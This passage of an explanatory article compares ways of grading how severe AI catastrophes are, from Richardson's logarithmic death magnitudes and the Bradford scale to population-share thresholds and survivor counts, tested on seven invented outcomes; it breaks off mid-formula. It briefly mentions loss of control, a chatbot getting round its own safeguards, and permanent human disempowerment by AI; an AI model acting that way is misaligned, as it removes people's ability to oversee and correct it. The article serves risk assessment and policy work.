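# Scales and metrics for grading the severity of AI catastrophes

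## What a severity measure does, and seven outcomes to test one on

A severity measure is a rule for giving a bad outcome a number or a label according to how bad it is. Governments, companies and researchers apply such rules to disasters that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or might cause, from a cyberattack that costs a few billion dollars to human extinction. Many of these rules count deaths or the share of a population that died. Others count lost money or sort outcomes under labels such as "severe" and "catastrophic", and a few try to estimate how much of humanity's future an outcome would destroy.

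Grading severity helps lawmakers specify how much harm obliges a company to report a dangerous incident, and it helps governments with limited budgets choose which dangers to prepare for. No grading method is generally accepted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists the measurement of severity among the gaps in the evidence on emerging AI risks, and notes that its contributors disagree about how severe the risks may become.

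A pandemic could kill a thousand people, a million, or any number in between. Some severity measures preserve these differences, while others put very different outcomes in the same grade. A planner who sees two scenarios graded "catastrophic" cannot tell from the grade that one would kill two hundred times as many people as the other. How finely a measure distinguishes outcomes depends on what it counts and what kind of scale it uses.

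### Severity, probability and hazard

Severity is how bad an outcome is if it happens, and probability is how likely it is to happen. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm (European Commission, *Article 3*).

The Act's definition doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity. A common way is to multiply them. Suppose one danger has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 20 million people, and another is certain to kill 20,000 people a year. Both come to 20,000 expected deaths a year. Reporting only that product hides a thousandfold difference in the severity of the outcomes, and a government would prepare for the two dangers in quite different ways.

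The *Definition* from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) describes a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage to property, or social, economic or environmental disruption. The strength of a hazard, such as an earthquake, does not by itself determine how severe the harm will be. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a UN guide, separates the hazard from exposure (the people and assets in its path) and vulnerability (whatever makes them easier to harm). The same malware might stop card payments for an hour in a country whose banks keep an offline backup, and for weeks in a country whose banks do not.

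AI policy has borrowed the distinction. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards". A single event can need a separate grade for each. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for deciding which AI incidents call for an international response and applies them to ten incidents. In one, a platform for AI agents left a database exposed. The resulting harm rated 2 to 3 on a five-level scale, but the harm an attacker could have done with the data rated 4 to 5.

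The labels that AI companies attach to their models grade what a model makes possible. They don't estimate how many people would be hurt, so they aren't severity grades, though they are easy to mistake for them. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises OpenAI's policy, a model counts as "High" if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and as "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones.

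Severity is also separate from cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause into misuse by people, misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and systemic effects that no single actor causes, and treats severity as a second dimension. A pandemic that kills 20 million people is equally severe whether a terrorist or a misaligned system released the pathogen.

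Whether severity should include duration is less settled. *Loss of control* is the usual term for a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2025 classification that separates severity (how many people the event affects and how badly) from persistence (how hard its consequences are to interrupt). A brief event that affects millions is then severe but has low persistence, and one that affects millions and can't be stopped is high on both. Other measures grade by recovery time, which makes duration part of the grade.

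### Ordinal and ratio scales

Two numerical grades may allow very different calculations. The usual explanation comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. He argued that these rules determine which calculations make sense, and he distinguished four types of scale, two of which matter most for severity.

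An ordinal scale has levels in a known order with no fixed distance between them. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the winner may finish a second ahead of the runner-up, who may finish ten minutes ahead of third place. Stevens's own example was the hardness of minerals. The numbers on an ordinal scale can be replaced with any others that keep the same order, because they show only the order.

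A ratio scale has a true zero, and "twice as much" is meaningful on it. Forty pennies, for example, are twice as much money as twenty, and zero pennies means no money. The only change that keeps a ratio scale intact is multiplying all its numbers by a constant, as in converting feet to inches.

The usual mistake with ordinal grades is to average them. If one country suffers three AI incidents in a year, of grades 1, 2 and 5 on a five-level scale, and its neighbour suffers three of grade 3, the averages are 2.67 and 3, so the neighbour seems to have had the worse year. If the scale's designers had numbered the top level 50 instead of 5, the levels would keep their order, but the same incidents would average 17.67 and 3, and the first country would seem to have had the worse year. The medians (the middle grade of each set) are 2 and 3 under both numberings, which is why Stevens allowed medians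 on ordinal scales and warned against means. He wrote that a mean of ordinal grades is in error to the extent that the steps between grades are unequal.

Statisticians have disputed this rule ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that forbidding methods by scale type does not work, since analysts who broke the rule have often reached useful results. They recall Frederic Lord's story about a professor whom students accuse of selling unusually low football jersey numbers to the freshman class. Jersey numbers only identify players, so by Stevens's rules their average means nothing, yet a statistician successfully tests the accusation by averaging them. Stevens himself conceded that means of ordinal data often give useful results.

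The objection holds for questions about the numbers themselves, like the one Lord's statistician had. Averaging severity grades is likewise harmless when the question is about the grades, such as whether one rater marks more leniently than another. But the average is misleading for someone who wants to know how much harm a country suffered, because the steps between grades are unequal. One step may separate dozens of deaths from thousands, and the next may separate thousands from tens of millions.

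Deaths and dollars are ratio quantities, so one can add them, average them and divide one amount by another. One can also take their logarithms, which Stevens allowed only for ratio scales. But the logarithms are not themselves on a ratio scale. The base-10 logarithm of 10,000 is 4, which is twice the logarithm of 100, but 10,000 is a hundred times 100.

A death count also supports ratio comparisons only of deaths. Calling an outcome with twice as many deaths twice as bad is a moral judgement. Someone who thinks the death of everybody is far more than twice as bad as the death of half, because no later generations would follow, will not measure severity by the death count alone.

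### Three ways to hide a continuum

A measure can have a ceiling, a point above which every outcome gets the same grade. Some ceilings are mathematical. Velleman and Wilkinson point out that fractions and percentages are bounded at both ends, and the share of a population that died can never exceed 100%. Other ceilings come from the choice of labels. Grey and Segerie's severity scale runs from individual and local harms through catastrophic risks to existential ones. Its top level includes extinction, a permanent totalitarian regime, and futures that contain more suffering than all of history so far. The scale gives these outcomes the same grade, although people disagree sharply about which would be worst.

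Lower categories can also group unequal outcomes. In the same scheme, "catastrophic" begins at roughly a tenth of the world's population and allows for eventual recovery, but Grey and Segerie also describe it as covering harm to millions or billions of people, a range of about a thousandfold. The fewer categories a scale has, the wider the range each must cover. A single threshold creates only two, so a threshold of 50 deaths puts 51 deaths and 20 million deaths in the same category.

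The treatment of loss of control has changed in this way. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the early literature on AI safety framed it mainly as a threshold event, in which people either control a sufficiently capable system or do not, and humanity's survival is at stake if they do not. But a chatbot that gets round one of its own safeguards is technically out of control too, so a yes-or-no test puts it in the same category as a global takeover. The paper treats loss of control as a matter of degree and cites a scheme of warning levels from 0 to 5. Six levels distinguish more cases than two, but the distances between the levels are unknown.

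Severity categories are useful for decisions such as whether a company must file a report, which need a yes or a no. A continuous number would only postpone the decision. Categories become misleading when people treat them as descriptions of the outcome.

Last, a measure may fail to register a kind of harm at all. This is the hardest failure to notice, because the measure still returns a grade. Gomez and colleagues ran into it with two of their ten incidents. One was the use of the chatbot Grok to make non-consensual sexual images, which peaked at about 6,700 an hour. The other was psychological harm among chatbot users. By OpenAI's own figures, about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users had risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Regulators treated both incidents as severe, but neither reached level 4 in any category of the five-level scale, because its numerical descriptors don't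 cover distress, emotional dependence or violated dignity. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale had no rule for adding categories together. The framework escalated the two incidents only after its designers grouped the individual cases and graded them as clusters.

Ten incidents is a small sample, and the people who graded them had also designed the criteria, but the mechanism does not depend on the sample. An outcome beyond a measure's ceiling still gets the top grade, while an outcome whose harm the measure does not capture is graded near the bottom, as if it were harmless. For example, a count of deaths gives zero to both a bank robbery and the permanent enslavement of every living person, if neither kills anyone.

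### The seven outcomes

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, a notion that goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose for good the ability to decide their own future. Many researchers, including Grey and Segerie, count it as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. Irrecoverable loss of control could lead to permanent disempowerment without causing extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes a range of such futures, from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and predicts that they would stay locked in indefinitely.

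The following seven outcomes are invented for comparison; they are not forecasts and have no probabilities assigned to them. They take place in a world of 8.2 billion people that produces about $111 trillion of goods and services a year. That is about the size of the real world economy in 2024, which the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* series puts at $111.7 trillion, compared with $118.4 trillion in 2025.

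| No. | Outcome | Deaths | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An attack on payment systems | None | $20 billion lost |
| 2 | A failure of the electricity grid | 20,000 | $1 trillion lost |
| 3 | An engineered pandemic | 20 million | $15 trillion lost |
| 4 | A global collapse, with recovery in a century | 4.1 billion | No figure set |
| 5 | Human extinction | 8.2 billion | No figure set |
| 6 | Permanent disempowerment | None | Incomes rise |
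| 7 | Everyone alive, for good, in conditions worse than death | None | No figure set |

Almost everyone would agree that outcomes 1 to 5 are in order of increasing severity. Outcomes 6 and 7 are chosen to break this pattern. Permanent disempowerment, outcome 6, has the same death toll as the payment attack and a better economic result, yet most people who think about it consider it far worse. No one dies in outcome 7 either, but each person's condition is by definition worse than death, so extinction may not be the worst outcome on the scale. Outcomes 4 and 5 are also useful to compare, because they differ by a factor of two in deaths and in one of them the survivors rebuild.

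The table gives no monetary figure for outcomes 4, 5 and 7 because different methods of pricing a collapsed or vanished economy give different results. The numbers in the left-hand column only identify the outcomes and don't rank them. The measures differ on, among other things, whether 6 belongs above or below 4, and whether 7 belongs above 5.

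## Counting deaths on a logarithmic scale

A disaster can kill anywhere from one person to all 8.2 billion. On a linear chart with room for the largest of these tolls, nearly every disaster in history would sit at the bottom edge. A logarithmic scale avoids this by giving equal space to equal ratios. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to get that number, so the logarithm of 100 is 2 and the logarithm of a million is 6.

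The British physicist and meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) graded wars by this logarithm, which he called the magnitude. A murder with one victim has magnitude 0, a massacre of a thousand people has magnitude 3, and the Second World War has a magnitude above 7. Each increase of 1 means ten times as many deaths.

### Richardson's deadly quarrels

Richardson was a Quaker who drove an ambulance in France during the First World War and made an early attempt to forecast the weather by calculation. According to MacTutor's online biography *Lewis Fry Richardson*, he retired in 1940 and then began to gather data on all "deadly quarrels" since the Napoleonic Wars. The term covered murders and riots as well as wars. His book, *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels*, came out in 1960, seven years after his death. A 2002 American Scientist article of the same name traces the idea of magnitude to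 astronomy, where the brightness of stars is measured on a logarithmic scale.

Richardson counted deaths partly because people do not agree on what a war is. In 1942 Quincy Wright of the University of Chicago published a list of conflicts that were legally wars or involved more than 50,000 troops, along with some smaller ones that had important legal results. Richardson (1944), in *The Distribution of Wars in Time*, objected that legality and political importance are always matters of opinion, and that what one person calls a war, another may call a mutiny or a mere incident. The number of people who died is a question of fact, though people often deliberately misstate it.

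A logarithmic scale is useful for death tolls even when they are uncertain. Richardson thought that ten years after a war ended, one could almost always establish its toll to within a factor of three. The base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.48, so an error of that size changes the magnitude by about half a point. A war of magnitude 6, give or take 0.5, may have killed as few as 316,000 people or as many as 3.2 million. That is a poor estimate, but it is good enough to tell a large war from a small one on a scale that begins with single murders.

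The scale also let him set aside the moral distinction between murder and war. He pointed out that one large group may condemn a killing as murder while another praises it as legitimate war, citing Ireland in 1921 and the Palestine of his own day.

Richardson used histories for wars, starting with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and national crime reports for murders. Neither kind of source covered riots, raids and small insurrections well, because historians found them too minor and criminologists found them too political. Richardson filled this gap by interpolation and extrapolation, and he admitted that his results there were weak. His catalogue covers roughly 1820 to 1950, and a later revision includes 315 conflicts of magnitude 2.5 or more, meaning at least about 300 deaths each.

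A count of deaths needs rules about whom to include. In 1944 Richardson counted everyone killed by the enemy, including people who starved in a siege, and soldiers who died of disease on campaign. He left out civilians who died in epidemics far from the fighting. According to American Scientist, his book excluded war-related famine and disease because their causes were too hard to disentangle. Such a rule can matter more than errors in counting. If a war kills 15 million people and helps spread an epidemic that kills another 45 million, its magnitude is 7.2 without the epidemic and 7.8 with it. The same question would come up after a long power grid failure, which would kill mostly through cold, thirst and untreated illness.

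Counting deaths also doesn't settle where one event ends and another begins. Wright's list included the First World War both as a whole and as a set of smaller wars, and Richardson counted it as five wars when he analysed the list. His comment on wars that merge and split was "Thinginess fails." A war that killed 10 million people has magnitude 7, but if it is split into five equal wars, each has magnitude 6.3, and none of the five grades reflects the total. Someone grading a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks would also have to choose whether to count it as one event or several.

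Richardson's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels, 1809-1949* (1984), a dataset based on his work, avoids the problem by listing pairs of opponents. It has 779 pairs, with magnitudes from 2.50 to 7.50. Each pair that fought each other in the Second World War has a magnitude of 7.50, so adding up the deaths in all the entries would count that war many times.

### From murders to world wars

Because every quarrel was on one scale, Richardson could add up the deaths at each magnitude. The two world wars killed about 36 million people, or 60 percent of everyone who died in a deadly quarrel over the 130 years. Quarrels of magnitude 0, which killed one to three people each, accounted for another 9.7 million deaths. The quarrels in between, including the Taiping Rebellion and the American Civil War, caused less than a quarter of the total.

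He could also study conflicts of similar size without first deciding which of them were wars. In 1944 he examined the 63 quarrels of about magnitude 4 (roughly 3,200 to 32,000 deaths) that began between 1820 and 1929. He compared the number that began each year with the Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that occur independently of each other. No such quarrel began in 63 of the 110 years (62 predicted), one began in 35 years (35.5 predicted), two in 9 years (10.2), three in 2 years (1.9) and four in a single year (0.3). Conflicts of this size therefore seemed to break out independently of each other. The dates on which the quarrels ended fit the distribution equally well.

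Richardson also argued that the sizes of conflicts follow a power law, meaning that the probability that a conflict kills x people is proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power. Clauset (2020), in *On the Frequency and Severity of Interstate Wars*, retested this claim with modern statistics on the 95 interstate wars that began from 1823 to 2003. Recorded battle deaths range from 1,000 to 16.6 million per war. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the best estimate of the power was −1.53, and the data were statistically indistinguishable from draws from a power law.

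With a power of −1.53, the share of wars that kill at least x people falls in proportion to x raised to the power −0.53, so wars at least ten times as deadly are about 3.4 times as rare. Each step up in magnitude therefore has about 3.4 times fewer wars, each with ten times the deaths, so total deaths roughly triple. This is why the few largest wars account for most of the recorded deaths.

Clauset illustrates power laws with people's heights. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone meeting them in random order would see long runs of tiny people and might conclude that giants did not exist. Similarly, Clauset found that fifty years or more with few large wars is quite normal under Richardson's model, which puts the chance of a war as deadly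 as the Second World War at about 43 percent per century. If AI disasters had a similar distribution, which nobody can yet check, a record of small incidents would be weak evidence against large ones.

The data contain no natural break at which to divide a continuous severity scale into a few categories. Under a power law, wars do not cluster around a typical size and no gap separates ordinary wars from catastrophic ones, so any line between the two divides a continuous range. The evidence for this is good for wars between states with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, but much weaker for riots and insurrections, where Richardson had to guess.

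### Magnitudes for other disasters

The familiar scales for natural hazards each measure the strength of one type of event, so they can't be used to compare an explosion with a flood. *A universal severity classification for natural disasters* (Caldera and Wirasinghe, 2021) reports a correlation of only 0.13 between an earthquake's Richter rating and the number of people it kills. The correlations for the usual volcanic eruption and tornado scales are 0.33 and 0.34. Wang (2022) proposed a scale that compares the strength of hazards across types, but it rates events as if the people and property at risk were average, so it also measures the hazard rather than the actual harm.

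The Bradford Disaster Scale, from the University of Bradford in England, applies Richardson's method to disasters in general. In *An Evaluation of Chemically Related Disasters Using the Bradford Disaster Scale*, Keller and Wilson define a disaster as an event that kills ten or more people over a relatively short time. They grade each disaster only by the base-10 logarithm of its deaths, a method they credit to Richardson. Their companion article, *Proposed Disaster Scale and Associated Model for Calculating Return Periods*, applies the same scale to natural and man-made disasters worldwide. A return period is the average interval between disasters of a given size.

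They did add classes, so each disaster has both a continuous magnitude and a whole-number class, which is the magnitude with its decimals cut off. The Flixborough chemical explosion of 1974 killed 28 people (magnitude 1.45), the 1989 crush at Hillsborough football stadium killed 95 by their count (1.98), and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 166 (2.22). Hillsborough is closer in magnitude to Piper Alpha than to Flixborough, but it is in Class 1 with Flixborough, while Piper Alpha is in Class 2.

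The boundaries of such classes are set by convention. Richardson rounded magnitudes to the nearest whole number, so his magnitude-6 conflicts ran from about 316,000 deaths to 3.2 million, while Class 6 on the Bradford scale runs from 1 million to 10 million. A disaster with 5 million deaths has a magnitude of 6.7 under either system, but Richardson's rounding puts it in magnitude 7 and the Bradford scale puts it in Class 6.

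Counting the disasters in each class can also mislead. Keller and Wilson list 901 disasters of Class 1 in Europe between 1888 and 1988, against 217 of Class 2, 19 of Class 3, four of Class 4 and one of Class 5. They suggest that emergency planners could concentrate on man-made disasters with 20 to 50 deaths, because these are so common. But a Class 1 disaster kills at most 100 people, so all 901 together killed at most about 90,000, fewer than the single Class 5 disaster, which killed at least 100,000.

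Keller and Wilson recommended extending the scale to injuries, economic losses and environmental damage. Keller, Meniconi and colleagues followed part of this recommendation in *Analysis of fatality, injury, evacuation and cost data* (1997). They collected incidents with at least five deaths, ten injuries, 50 evacuations or $1 million of damage, and converted the figures to magnitudes. Using logarithms for every kind of harm makes their distributions comparable, but harms with the same magnitude are not equally severe, since a million dollars and a million deaths both have the logarithm 6.

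Caldera and Wirasinghe grade disasters by human and economic impact on a single scale. They argue that words such as "catastrophe" are too broad, since people apply that word both to Hurricane Mitch, which killed 11,000 people in 1998, and to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000. Their scale has eleven levels, from 0 for no impact to 10 for worldwide devastation. Levels 1 to 9 each span a factor of ten in the number of people, and levels 2 to 9 each span a factor of ten in economic damage. Level 5 covers 10,000 to 100,000 people, and level 10 starts at 1 billion people or $1 trillion of damage. The rating depends on what they call the most influential impact factor. The scheme also ranks six words for disasters, from "emergency" to "apocalypse".

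The choice of factor can greatly change an event's level. The 2004 tsunami killed more than 35,000 people in Sri Lanka and caused $1.32 billion of damage, while a 2013 flood in Alberta, Canada, killed four people and caused $5.7 billion of damage. The tsunami is at level 5 and the flood at level 1 when measured by deaths, but both are at level 7 when measured by money.

Bradford's classes and Caldera and Wirasinghe's levels both turn a continuous quantity into an ordinal scale with unusually regular boundaries. Unlike most ordinal grades, a Bradford class gives the death toll to within a factor of ten. Caldera and Wirasinghe's level 10 has no upper limit, so it gives only a minimum death toll for the worst outcomes.

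### The seven outcomes in logarithms

The table applies these measures to the seven test cases. Keller and Wilson's published classes stop at 6, so the table extends their rule to higher classes. "Universal level" is the level in Caldera and Wirasinghe's scheme, given first by deaths and then by money lost.

| No. | Outcome | Magnitude | Bradford class | Universal level, deaths | Universal level, money |
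|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment attack | Undefined | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | Grid failure | 4.30 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | Pandemic | 7.30 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | Global collapse | 9.61 | 9 | 10 | No figure set |
| 5 | Extinction | 9.91 | 9 | 10 | No figure set |
| 6 | Permanent disempowerment | Undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Conditions worse than death | Undefined | 0 | 0 | No figure set |

The magnitude rises by exactly 3 from the grid failure to the pandemic, because the pandemic kills a thousand times as many people. It rises by 2.31 from the pandemic to the collapse, a 205-fold increase in deaths. These differences remain visible on the logarithmic scale, which ranks outcomes 2 to 5 in the expected order.

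Extinction has a magnitude only 0.30 higher than a collapse that kills half of humanity, because doubling the number of deaths adds the base-10 logarithm of 2, which is about 0.30. The difference between one death and two is the same size on this scale.

The difference in magnitude between the death of half of humanity and extinction, about 0.3, is smaller than the error Richardson accepted. A magnitude of 9.61, give or take 0.5, covers every toll from 1.3 billion to 13 billion, and the upper figure exceeds the world's population. Keller and Wilson's list of notable disasters includes the gas leak at Bhopal, India, with 2,000 deaths and a magnitude of 3.00, but the correct magnitude for that toll is 3.30. An error of that size is easy to miss in a column of logarithms, and at the top of the scale it would make human extinction look like the death of half of humanity.

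Averaging magnitudes gives very large events much less weight than averaging death tolls does. The grid failure and the pandemic have an average magnitude of 5.80, which corresponds to 632,000 deaths, but their average death toll is about 10 million. The lower figure is the geometric mean of the two tolls (the square root of their product). Someone who wants the expected number of deaths from several possible disasters has to convert the magnitudes back into deaths before averaging.

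Outcomes 1, 6 and 7 have no magnitude, because they involve no deaths and zero has no logarithm. Magnitude 0 means one death, and measuring deaths in thousands would lower every magnitude by 3. Adding 1 to the death toll before taking the logarithm gives an event without deaths a value of 0 and barely changes the large magnitudes. Bradford's lowest class has a similar effect, since its published range begins at zero deaths. But adding 1 gives the payment attack, permanent disempowerment and the world in which everyone lives in conditions worse than death the same grade, which is lower than the grade for a single murder.

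Caldera and Wirasinghe's levels partly avoid this because they can count people whom an event injures, displaces or otherwise affects. Outcomes 6 and 7 affect everyone alive, so both reach level 10 on that measure. A harmless event that affected more than a billion people for an afternoon would also reach level 10. On the scheme's financial measure, a loss of $1 trillion puts the grid failure at the top level, along with the pandemic that cost fifteen times as much. That loss is less than one percent of a year's world output.

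### How people read large death tolls

Keller and Wilson gave a psychological reason for their scale, writing that disasters typically kill between ten and a million people and that the human mind often has difficulty perceiving differences across that range. They offered no experiment to support this. Psychologists, including Paul Slovic, use the term psychophysical numbing for a related tendency, in which each additional death seems to matter less than the one before.

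Magnitude behaves the same way. A second death raises it by 0.30, while one more death in a disaster that has already killed a million people raises it by about 0.0000004. Using magnitude to measure how bad an outcome is therefore makes numbing a rule. By that measure, an increase from one death to ten is as bad as an increase from 820 million to 8.2 billion, although the second increase adds more than 7 billion deaths.

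Richardson instead used the magnitude to sort quarrels of very different sizes, and used this way it can counteract numbing. A reader may feel much the same about 20,000 deaths and 20 million, because both are too large to picture. Grades of 4.3 and 7.3 are plainly different, provided the reader knows that each whole step is a factor of ten.

How useful a chart is depends on the sizes of the outcomes it compares. Suppose a bar 10 centimetres tall represents extinction. On an ordinary scale, the bar for the collapse is 5 centimetres tall, the bar for the pandemic is a quarter of a millimetre, and the bar for the grid failure is too small to see. On a logarithmic scale, the grid failure's bar is 4.3 centimetres tall, the pandemic's 7.4 and the collapse's 9.7. The logarithmic chart makes the smaller disasters visible, but it also makes the collapse look almost as bad as extinction, even though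 the collapse leaves 4.1 billion people alive.

Even careful readers of a logarithmic scale can miss a nearly fourfold difference in deaths. *The Statistics of War* (2002), a University of Houston radio essay on Richardson's work by the engineer John Lienhard, claims that murders have killed about as many people as world wars. According to figures in American Scientist, the smallest quarrels killed 9.7 million people and the world wars killed 36 million. Lienhard does not explain the basis for his comparison, but on a logarithmic axis starting at 0, the two totals would be at 6.99 and 7.56, which look close together.

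Richardson sorted quarrels by magnitude and then added up the actual deaths in each group. Only the second step showed that two wars had killed more people than all the other quarrels together. A planner can likewise use magnitudes to arrange scenarios on one page and print the death toll next to each.

For the worst outcomes, the death toll also needs to be reported alongside the population size. The American Scientist article ends with a war of magnitude 9.8, after which "no one would say anything at all". That magnitude is about 6.3 billion deaths, roughly everyone alive in 2002. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the same number of deaths would leave 1.9 billion survivors.

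## Counting the share of the population killed, and the survivors

The wars of China's Three Kingdoms period killed an estimated 38 million people in the third century, nearly a fifth of a world population of about 200 million. The same number of deaths today would be fewer than one person in 200. Dividing deaths by population shows this difference, which a death count alone does not.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, compiled 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015 and estimated the world's population at the time of each. The Second World War has the highest death toll, about 73 million, but it killed only 3.2 percent of the people then alive. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed about 13 million, or 5.4 percent. The highest share in the collection is 19 percent, for the Three Kingdoms wars.

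Calculating the share killed requires estimates of the death toll and the population, and both are poor for early centuries. Estimates of the An Lushan rebellion's toll range from 8 million to 36 million, so it may have killed anywhere from 3.3 to 15 percent of humanity. Historians long relied on a fall in the Chinese tax census, which might partly reflect a shortage of tax collectors after the rebellion.

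Shares also make old wars look larger. Scaled to the 2015 population, the An Lushan rebellion's 13 million deaths become 389 million. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths began every 93 years on average in the raw figures and every 35 years in the rescaled ones. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that violence has declined, used rescaled figures. Cirillo and Taleb side with a critic, Robert Epstein, who asked why anyone should be content with a merely relative decline. By that logic, Epstein wrote, two million war deaths a year might seem satisfactory in a world of nine billion people.

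Epstein's objection holds for the victims, since a death is as great a loss however many people are alive. But the share killed also indicates how many people are left to grow food, run hospitals and raise children. That matters most in the worst outcomes, when society may not survive.

### Where people draw the line

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, used absolute numbers. In their view, a disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage is a global catastrophe, and one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage is not. They saw no need yet for a precise cut-off between the two. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, gave their definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion "or more", which turns the upper example into a threshold. A fixed number of deaths also becomes a smaller share as the population grows. Ten million people were 4.2 percent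 of humanity at the time of the An Lushan rebellion and are 0.12 percent of today's 8.2 billion.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a world population below 5,000. Its participants were experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who worked on the tournament, described both categories as types of existential catastrophe, although humanity could recover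 from losing a tenth of its members.

The five-year window excludes slow disasters. According to the blog post *the extinction tournament*, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20 percent of the world's population, but over a few decades. If those deaths were spread evenly over 40 years, about 2.5 percent of the original population would die in each five-year period.

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) counts deaths over years or decades. It defines "global decimation" as the loss of at least 10 percent of the population and "global catastrophic risk" as the probability of losing 25 percent. Both definitions also require severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply. The 10 percent level represents a loss with historical precedents, and the 25 percent level an unprecedented one. Kemp and colleagues call the levels partly arbitrary and intend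 them as rules of thumb. An event that killed 15 percent of humanity in three years would be a catastrophe in the tournament but at most a global decimation in *Climate Endgame*.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) kept the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports LEAP's survey of experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of such an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly and at 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. The median expert also gave a 62 percent chance by 2050 to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

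The larger cut-off is about 820 million deaths, 16 million times the smaller one. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed 20 million people would meet only the lower cut-off, as would a railway accident with 60 victims. The 62 percent figure therefore doesn't show how large an event the experts expect. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and next from military systems. Transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower.

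Other surveys of AI researchers do not use a population share. A 2023 survey asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 respondents gave a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the question to the audience of an event at Harvard. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, and the paper attributes the difference partly to the audience being self-selected. The question combines extinction with disempowerment, which need not kill anyone, and it excludes a collapse that kills half of humanity if the survivors recover.

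The table applies the cut-offs to the seven test cases, assuming that the deaths in the collapse and the extinction happen within five years.

| Label | Requirement | Outcomes that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Major harm event (LEAP) | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Global catastrophe (2008 book) | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage | 3, 4, 5 |
| Catastrophe (tournament, LEAP) | More than 10% dead within five years | 4, 5 |
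| Global decimation (climate paper) | 10% dead, critical systems disrupted | 4, 5 |
| Global catastrophe (climate paper) | 25% dead, critical systems disrupted | 4, 5 |
| Extinction (tournament) | Fewer than 5,000 people alive | 5 |
| Extinction or disempowerment (2023 survey) | No number | 5, 6, perhaps 7 |

The payment attack and the grid failure fall in the range that Bostrom and Cirkovic left vague. The cut-offs based on a share of the population group the death of half of humanity with extinction, and only the tournament's count of survivors separates the two.

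### Counting the survivors

A disaster that kills 99 percent of humanity causes only a tenth more deaths than one that kills 90 percent, but it leaves a tenth as many survivors. This difference can be measured with a survivor score, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the original population to the number of survivors. Each increase of 1 in the score means a tenth as many survivors.

| Outcome | Share killed | Survivors | Death magnitude | Survivor score |
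|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid failure | 0.00024% | 8.2 billion | 4.301 | 0.000001 |
| Pandemic | 0.24% | 8.18 billion | 7.301 | 0.001 |
| Global collapse | 50% | 4.1 billion | 9.613 | 0.301 |
| 99% killed | 99% | 82 million | 9.909 | 2 |
| 5,000 people left | 99.99994% | 5,000 | 9.914 | 6.21 |
| Extinction | 100% | 0 | 9.914 | Infinite |

The death magnitude barely changes between the death of half of humanity and extinction, while the survivor score rises from 0.3 to infinity. The survivor score is almost the same for the grid failure and the pandemic, because nearly everyone survives both. The payment attack, permanent disempowerment and the world with conditions worse than death all score exactly 0.

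Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, used deaths for ordinary disasters and survivors for those close to extinction. For wars, he took the chance of exceeding a given death toll to fall in proportion to that toll raised to the power 0.41. The data include no event that killed most of humanity, so he had to guess how to extend this pattern. One formula he considered is

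1/D = 1/S + 1/T

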